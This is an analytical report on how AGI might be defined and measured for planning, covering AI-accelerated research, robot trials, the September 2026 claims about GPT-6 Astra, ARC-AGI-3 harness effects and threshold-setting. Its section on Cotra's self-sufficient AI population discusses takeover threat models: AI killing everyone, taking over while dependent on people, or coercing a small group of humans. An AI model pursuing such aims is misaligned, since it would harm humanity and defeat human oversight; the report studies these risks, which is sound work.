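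Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. It estimates that its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, but the two estimates cover different periods and different models.

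Staff estimates are much higher but much less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought, and because one person's speedup can differ from the whole company's.

Experiments give firmer results on a smaller scale. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the result arose because better researchers chose the better model. But this pilot tested only one task, which had a clear goal, and it compared two AI models rather than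 AI with no AI.

METR has also compared the costs of human and AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. People were better value once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,300. Newer models may well have changed that, but the method suits planners because it puts labour, chips and AI on one scale.

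Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on whether its current pace is compared with its old pace or with the pace it would have now without AI. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By METR's central estimates, that could still have been true in October. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its pace by only about 1.7.

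If the threshold is measured against past progress, however, a company that makes two years of progress in one has arguably met it. Cotra reads the METR report and Anthropic's policy this way, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two documents use different baselines, though, because the 2025 policy used the average pace from 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later period, in which progress may have been unusually slow. A planner who adopts "twice as fast" as a threshold therefore needs to specify the pace it is compared with.

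## AGI as acting in the physical world

AI research happens mostly on computers, so an AI system could automate it without being able to handle physical objects. Some definitions of AGI would count such a system, but others also require the ability to do physical work. Because robots lag well behind language models, that requirement can delay the arrival date by years or even decades.

### Whether AGI needs a body

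*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, holds that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a requirement for AGI. It allows that a system might need a body to learn some things about the world. In that case, developing AGI would involve robots, even though testing for it still would not. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their score, and the LEAP panel considers only non-physical tasks. Gubrud's 1997 definition did cover physical work, since it included nearly all industrial and military jobs.

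The best argument for excluding physical ability from the definition of AGI is that a paralysed person can be as intelligent as anybody else. But employers pay for a great deal of work that nobody can do from a desk, and a definition based on "most economically valuable work" has to count it. The two sides mostly disagree because they are answering different questions: what makes a mind intelligent, and what work a system can do.

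### Making coffee and assembling furniture

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee (Gunz 2026, *The robot coffee test*). His remark became a test of general intelligence called the coffee test. A prediction-market question, *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing…*, requires the robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients, and make the coffee. A vending machine can do the last step, but the hard part is working in an unfamiliar house, where the coffee may be in an unlabelled jar and the coffee maker may be a model the robot has never used.

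Part of physical competence can be tested without a robot. *can claude teach me to make coffee*, a post from December 2025, describes a trial in which a person served as the body and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the instructions. The model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without help. The post estimates that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the task, which works out to one such mistake every 2.3 minutes. At that rate, the chance of finishing without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. One trial of a model that is now a year old can't establish a reliable rate, but it suggests that better hands alone would not have been enough to complete the task unaided in 2025.

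The model car in Metaculus's harder question tests assembly, which depends less on exploring and more on fitting parts together in the right order. The closest evidence comes from furniture assembly. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots for Epoch AI on 14 tasks, including building an IKEA dressing table that the robot had not trained on in at most four times the time a person needs. In the best attempt they found, a robot in Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. They gave the task the lowest of their five grades. Robots could already do some of the separate steps, and one had plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each.

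### What a fair trial would have to fix

A company can keep filming a robot until an attempt works. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a fair trial has to fix the number of attempts in advance and count them all. The trial also needs many attempts, because a robot would have to succeed 59 times out of 59 before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 95%.

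Those attempts should take place in different homes. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a test in simulated homes, Google's Gemma model passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. In seven of eight homes, it also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Real homes add problems that a simulation may leave out. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* mentions a robot that walked well on almost every surface until it reached a very high-friction carpet.

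The rules also have to define what counts as human help. The company 1X sells a home robot whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). An expert's help would invalidate a test of autonomy. The wording of a request can also help the robot. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* describes an air-fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task. Testers should word every request as an ordinary householder would.

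The control software matters as much as the wording. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original software and in all ten with better software. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

How fast a robot must work should depend on the plan. Rivière and Denain found that robots usually take three to ten times as long as people, so making a coffee that takes a person seven minutes would take a robot 21 to 70. A householder who is out at work may not mind, but a café could not use such a robot.

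### Demonstrations and measured results

Companies have released many impressive videos of robots. In January 2026, the American company Figure showed one of its humanoid robots unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot at the university that makes coffee in a busy kitchen, though a busy kitchen is not necessarily unfamiliar to the robot.

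The newest example is a video described in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026). The video, released in early December and sped up fourfold, shows a humanoid cooking a burger and cleaning up in one continuous take. This looks like real progress, because in February Rivière and Denain had found no robot that had even attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or salad. The single take rules out editing, but not earlier failed takes or weeks of practice in the same kitchen.

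Robots can complete a task once and still be far from doing it reliably. Benjie Holson designed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household chores and expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones. Robots did nearly all of the chores within three months, Holson told Scientific American. But robots from Physical Intelligence, a company that took up the challenge, succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, according to Rivière and Denain.

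Measured success rates vary mainly with how controlled the setting is:

| System | Task and setting | Success rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | The company |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 | Tasks, or pairings of task and robot, that were new to the model | 60–80% | The company |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
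| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | The company |

Figure's trial, published in September 2026, is the closest of these to the coffee test. The robot had to tidy toys into a basket, fold towels or make a bed, using objects it had not seen before. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that each item had a time limit, a partly finished chore earned no credit, and the robot failed automatically if a person stepped in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a Russian newspaper column. If it had a 56% chance at each chore and the three were independent, it would complete all of them about 18% of the time. Figure had also trained the robot on these three chores in other places, so the trial is little evidence of how it would handle a chore it had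 never practised.

Physical Intelligence tested that more directly. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) reports success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, including making espresso. The model could also press the plunger of a French press without specific training. For longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to talk it through each step. The researchers could then train it on those instructions to do the job alone.

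The independent test used a simulation, but it shows that language models have more difficulty handling objects than walking. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine language models control of a humanoid with three-fingered hands. All nine walked to their goal every time. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models that moved a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms, without using its fingers.

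Robots are much more dependable where a company can arrange the building around them. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot worked behind extra safety barriers and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots that pick up varied items succeed more than 99% of the time. By late 2026 robots were doing useful physical work, but none of these trials comes close to showing that a robot could reliably make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens.

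### A self-sufficient AI population

A robot that passed the coffee test would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, Planned Obsolescence newsletter, January 2026) proposes a much more demanding criterion, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

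To keep running, the AI systems would first need robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. For a while they could multiply without building anything, by making themselves more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would eventually have to replace materials that ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

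Written instructions might not be enough for AI to do physical work. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could relearn the rest by trial and error.

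Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar definition. According to Coinlive, he would call an AI an AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans disappeared. This definition mostly tests capability because it assumes the body, whereas Cotra's requires the robots, mines and factories to exist already.

### Why the date depends on deployment

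An AI system might be able to run a power station while people still run all of them. If everybody died at that point, the system might not manage to build robots before the electricity failed. The criterion therefore depends on deployment, which Cotra considers an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can, no more than a couple of years after the technology is ready. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with human abilities to the hundreds of millions that would be needed. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't.

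A simple calculation illustrates their disagreement. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, which fits Cotra's guess that an AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. Reaching 100 million would take more than 13 years. Durability matters even more. If each robot broke down after a week and could not be repaired, only about 100,000 would be working at the end of the tenth year.

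Cotra thinks robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do, while Lee emphasises hands, energy use and repairs. One result from Ai and colleagues supports Lee a little, because humans controlling a robot remotely did only about as well as π0.7, at least at first. Ten expert operators who had never folded shirts with that type of robot succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7.

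### The forecast and the ambiguous period

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra underestimated AI's progress on software tasks in 2026, which is a reason to take her earlier date seriously. But software can spread in a day, and Lee's examples are all machines that people have to build and maintain. Cotra also thinks very intelligent systems might manage without humanoid robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines, though neither she nor Lee can give a firm probability for that.

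Nobody could observe the arrival directly, because the only complete test would be to remove all the people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and many robots are working, but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Keeping staff out of a data centre and its power station for a month would reveal some of the remaining dependence on people, but not the need for them to replace parts that wear out after five years.

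Cotra therefore suggests tracking how many people the existing AI population needs to keep going. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today. She would worry most when it fell to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts that thousands could ever be enough, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site. The count would still give planners years of information before the final threshold if somebody mapped which jobs the supply chain depends on.

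### Which plans need a physical criterion

Self-sufficiency matters most for the risk that AI deliberately kills everyone, because an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also end its own existence. This is only limited reassurance, since an AI might misjudge its position or not care about surviving. Cotra also notes that AI systems could take over the world while still relying on people for physical work, and says that safety measures certainly should not wait for self-sufficiency.

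Ministries planning for manual jobs also need a physical criterion, and the cost of each finished task in ordinary workplaces, including the wages of people who help the robots, is a better threshold than full autonomy. If a robot needs a person's help for 5% of its working time, one person can look after up to 20 robots, and a warehouse could lose most of its staff while every robot in it still failed the coffee test. For industrial or military planning, the useful figures are how many robots factories produce, how long the robots last, and how many production steps still need people.

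A physical criterion would be met too late for plans about office work, automated AI research or cyberattacks, since none of these requires a robot. It would also be met too late for plans about biological weapons, because a person can do the laboratory work with expertise from a model.

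## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Neither said which definition of AGI it met, and robots at the time still could not reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Much of the argument that followed was about one benchmark, on which Astra had two very different scores.

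### Earlier declarations

Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, made the case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford University. They pointed out that these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A model learns only to predict the next word, but doing this well takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that mastering language gives a system a much broader ability. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech without affecting their mathematics or chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models.

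Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees with him about generality. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn better. In February 2026 a comment in *Nature* supported Agüera y Arcas's view, arguing that human-level intelligence was already here.

The next month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. Fortune (2026) reports that he then hedged, telling Fridman that "you said a billion" and "you didn't say forever". His example, according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*, was an AI agent that creates a digital influencer or a small app that becomes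 an instant hit and fades after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Fridman had asked about an AI that could do Huang's job, and Huang himself estimated that AI could not. An app's brief success would also be weak evidence of ability, because if enough agents launch apps, one may succeed by luck.

### From Altman's forecast to Huang's post

On 26 August TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), based on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), Sam Altman said the company would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, who runs its research, thought OpenAI was about 80% of the way there, though Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring this. Altman expected Astra to be the company's first model that could invent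 important new things, an ability he considered especially close to what he means by AGI. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by paid work, most of which involves no invention.

Eight days later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra to reporters. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had changed in April, so such a remark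 no longer had consequences under it.

Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought "most people's AGI threshold" would fall around the previous model, Astra or the next one. OpenAI's founders had once expected a moment everybody would recognise, but he said it hadn't happened like that. The nearest he came to a criterion was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing notes.

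On 6 September Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team." He added that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train Astra and that 400,000 more were coming. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. When OpenAI's own account announced Astra, it listed benchmark scores and did not use the term AGI.

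Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar company this time. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* attributes to him and Nvidia a definition under which AGI would score in the top tier on professional exams in many fields. He didn't mention that definition either, though it would have been easy to check.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria in his bet with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The bet requires eight. Astra would probably have done better on the score out of 100 for human mental abilities, which Marcus had co-authored. He had signed up to both standards before Astra existed, so he didn't design either to fail it, but he could still choose between them after seeing the result.

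### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

The benchmark in the argument was ARC-AGI-3. Its design goes back to 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

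The first two versions of the test were puzzles. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles have to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's technical report, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved every task in the second. AI scores took four years to rise from 0% to 5% on the first version. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

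ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions they take. A system that needs 500 actions for a level that people typically finish in 50 has solved the level but learned it slowly. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This median excludes people who gave up, so the standard is slightly higher than the typical player's performance.

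No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. By late July Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra nearly finished the test. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* with the standard-harness scores for November, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month.

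| Model | Date | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

On the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games.

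### Why the harness made such a difference

On the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The results suggest that memory limited Astra more than reasoning did. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the best result at the highest level. On the adapted harness, every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". In the games Astra solved on both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens on the adapted one, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

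ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a customer would get. The rankings can also differ, as Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but behind it on the adapted one. If an agency had adopted a 90% threshold in March without specifying the harness, the same model would have both passed and failed in September.

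Brockman's view that the form of memory is a detail supports using the adapted score, as does the case for testing a whole product. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, and no model in the table had done so by early December.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove that AGI had arrived, and repeated this when Astra saturated it. The games are small and have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most jobs are much less predictable. The series is meant to find things that people can learn easily and AI can't. A low score reveals one such gap, and others may remain after a system scores well.

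The score also measures efficiency only by the moves a system makes in a game. It leaves out the text the system was trained on and the computing used beforehand, an omission Bach objects to. Running Astra was also expensive. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra's cheapest run on the adapted harness cost about $17,300, enough to pay people to complete almost a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

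ARC Prize replaces each version of its test as AI catches up, and is considering future versions on recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether it would ever accept that AGI had arrived. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This rule is demanding, and whether AI meets it depends on how hard people look for such tasks. In November Google DeepMind was still offering money for everyday questions that leading models get wrong, so by Chollet's rule AGI had probably not arrived.

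### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore assessed Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed since Turing, including the coffee test and the Marcus–Brundage tasks.

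Astra's record on ordinary benchmarks was strong but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had run several of the other proposed tests on Astra. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Astra might well pass both, but a claim that it is AGI shouldn't rest on other models' results.

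The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem raises the same difficulty. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published the solution two days after Huang's post, and it was easy to take as confirmation.

The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra is AGI. But a security agency assessing OpenAI's capabilities should take it into account, and worry more about the internal model than about the one that prompted the announcements.

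### Forrester's verdict

The research company Forrester had an advantage over the other participants because it had published its criteria in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals by itself across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It also predicted four stages and expected the first, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester applied these criteria to Astra and declared that the first stage had arrived.

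Forrester was most confident about tool-building, because Astra had written its own programs while playing ARC-AGI-3. It judged that Astra only just met the standard for learning, because the model loses what it learns when a session ends. Collaboration was the weakest of the three. Astra can ask questions to clarify a goal but doesn't do so reliably, and it doesn't adapt to a colleague over several months.

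Because the criteria were published in advance, this verdict can be checked, and it has some problems. Forrester mentions Astra's programs together with its 62.7% score, but ARC Prize saw Astra write them on a third harness, which let it run code. That still counts as building tools, but Astra didn't earn the score that way. The first stage also requires a system to carry out related tasks over several days, and Forrester cites no evidence that Astra can.

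The larger problem is that Astra could reach Forrester's first stage of AGI without meeting Forrester's general definition of AGI. A system in the first stage works within one domain under close supervision, while the definition calls for autonomous work across many domains. Hardly anyone would dispute that a supervised system can now do useful work in one field, and Forrester's announcement is consistent with Marcus's view that AGI has not arrived.

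### How much a declaration is worth

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and it sells the chips that OpenAI uses. Crusoe was trying to raise about $3 billion, and "the birthplace of AGI" would appeal to investors. These interests don't make the claim false, but they reduce how much anybody can learn from it. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that Astra meets some stated definition of AGI. The planner also believes that Huang would announce AGI with a probability of 90% if it did and 80% if it didn't. After the announcement, the chance that it does is

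(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%.

Huang's post should hardly change the planner's mind. Others in the argument had interests too. Forrester's article ends by offering clients a guidance session, Marcus is known for his scepticism, and ARC Prize would have less to do if AGI had arrived. But ARC Prize published its testing code and its scores under both conditions, so readers can check the scores themselves.

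A statement is more informative when it could harm the speaker's interests. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web reports that he called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A slowdown would be expensive for OpenAI, although a warning about a powerful product can also advertise it.

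Investors have a financial incentive to be right. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the first trading day after the post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2% while those of CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%. The economist Basil Halperin considers share prices a poor guide because they reflect too many other things, such as competition between AI companies. He prefers real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who expected 10% growth would push them to around 10%.

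Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres, but Astra added very little to the rise. Roytburg also cites research by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors evidently didn't expect Astra to transform the economy soon. They may be underestimating AI, as most forecasters have. Interest rates also can't show whether Astra is AGI under a definition based on ability.

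## How the criteria compare and how to set a planning threshold

Whether AI had reached AGI by the end of 2026 depends on the criterion. The table lists the main ones in roughly the order AI is likely to meet them. "Early" means before AI can do most office jobs, and "late" means afterwards.

| Criterion | What somebody observes | Who judges | Met by December 2026? | Timing | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
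| Training compute above 10^25 operations | Number of chips, their speed and hours of use | The developer, then the European Commission | Yes, by 2024 | Early | Stay just under the limit |
| Parity with professionals on GDPval | Blind comparisons of finished work | Experts, in OpenAI's own test | Yes, by February 2026 | Early | Pick tidy tasks |
| 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Moves needed to learn simple games | ARC Prize | Only on an adapted harness | Early | Tune the harness |
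| AI research at twice its earlier pace | How fast models improve | The developer, and METR in one case | Arguably, at Anthropic | Early | Choose a convenient baseline |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | One system passing four tests | Metaculus, or three people if users dispute the result | Nobody has demonstrated it | Early, but the verdict may come late | Train on the four tasks |
| Half of month-long software tasks | Tasks that a program can score | METR | No; the record is at least 16 hours | Early | Exploit flaws in the scoring |
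| 100 points for mental abilities | Results in ten domains | Whoever does the grading | No in 2025 (57 points); no newer official score | Late | Train on similar questions |
| Most economically valuable work | Comparisons with workers in every sector | No agreed judge | No | Late | Choose what "most" means |
| Coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | A robot's attempts in real homes | No agreed judge | No | Late | Publish only the best attempt |
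| 10% annual growth | Economic output | Statistical agencies | No | Late | Hard to fake, though a rebound from a slump looks similar |
| A self-sufficient AI population | How many people AI still needs | No agreed judge | No | Last | Dispute how replaceable the remaining workers are |

AI has mostly met the criteria that are easy to test and failed those that depend on changes outside the laboratory. People can also manipulate results on a criterion in either direction, since a developer gains from a high score when it has a product to sell and from a low score when its model is close to a safety limit.

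### What could change the order

Part of the order in which the criteria will be met follows from their definitions. AI can't complete month-long tasks 80% of the time before it completes them half the time, and a self-sufficient AI population needs robots that can do much more than make coffee. The rest of the order has to be forecast. If METR's trends continue, AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by some point between early 2027 and early 2028, but no comparable trend exists for household robots or economic growth.

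Better memory would change several rows, because a model that learned from experience would score higher on mental abilities, do better on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness and probably handle long office projects more reliably. Faster AI research could shorten the gaps between criteria from years to months. Growth might also come before household robots if companies reorganised office work unusually quickly, or long after them if governments kept AI out of whole professions. A planner should therefore not wait for one criterion on the assumption that the others will follow in order.

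### Who writes, certifies and revises the threshold

In the June 2026 paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes DAF-AGI, a method for judging claims that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim can succeed if AGI means high performance on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under DeepMind's levels, under the psychological profile (because current systems have poor long-term memory) and under Chollet's test of learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI has replaced workers.

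Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did all the scoring, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same results. One verdict is also dated because it relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Models have since completed the harder ARC-AGI-3 on an adapted harness. But the disagreement doesn't depend on the exact scores. A claimant who picks the tasks can truthfully call a system "better than a well-educated adult", even if the system doesn't match the adult in everything.

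Whoever chooses the definition therefore has power over whether AGI is judged to have arrived. Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote the threshold, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal against it, and who may revise it. Revisions should be recorded and apply only to later results, or the losing side could change the threshold after a result. Even open revisions can cause problems. ARC Prize published its reasons for replacing the first version of its test, but a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on the next, so a planner has to name the version.

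Most governments will borrow thresholds that a few laboratories, regulators and benchmark designers have written. Aguilera Briones argues that they can still keep enough expertise to test a borrowed threshold and reject a revision that doesn't suit them. Keeping that expertise is a sensible minimum and costs far less than building a national AI industry.

### The case against planning around AGI

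Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think planners should stop treating AGI as an event. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders could see that they had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war almost immediately. For AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of ability with special significance and expect economic effects to take decades, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work.

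Capability is how well a system solves the problems people give it, and power is what people allow it to do, such as spending money or directing staff. An AI might know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to replace one, because society wouldn't let it run large experiments on people. A claim that AI outperforms people at most jobs is therefore partly a claim about laws and workplaces. Laboratory tests couldn't confirm it, and by the time AI had spread widely enough to confirm it, the answer would come too late to help with planning.

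Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should change nothing for businesses or policymakers. The declarations of September 2026 support this conclusion, since neither Brockman nor Huang gave a test for AGI and investors barely changed their expectations of growth.

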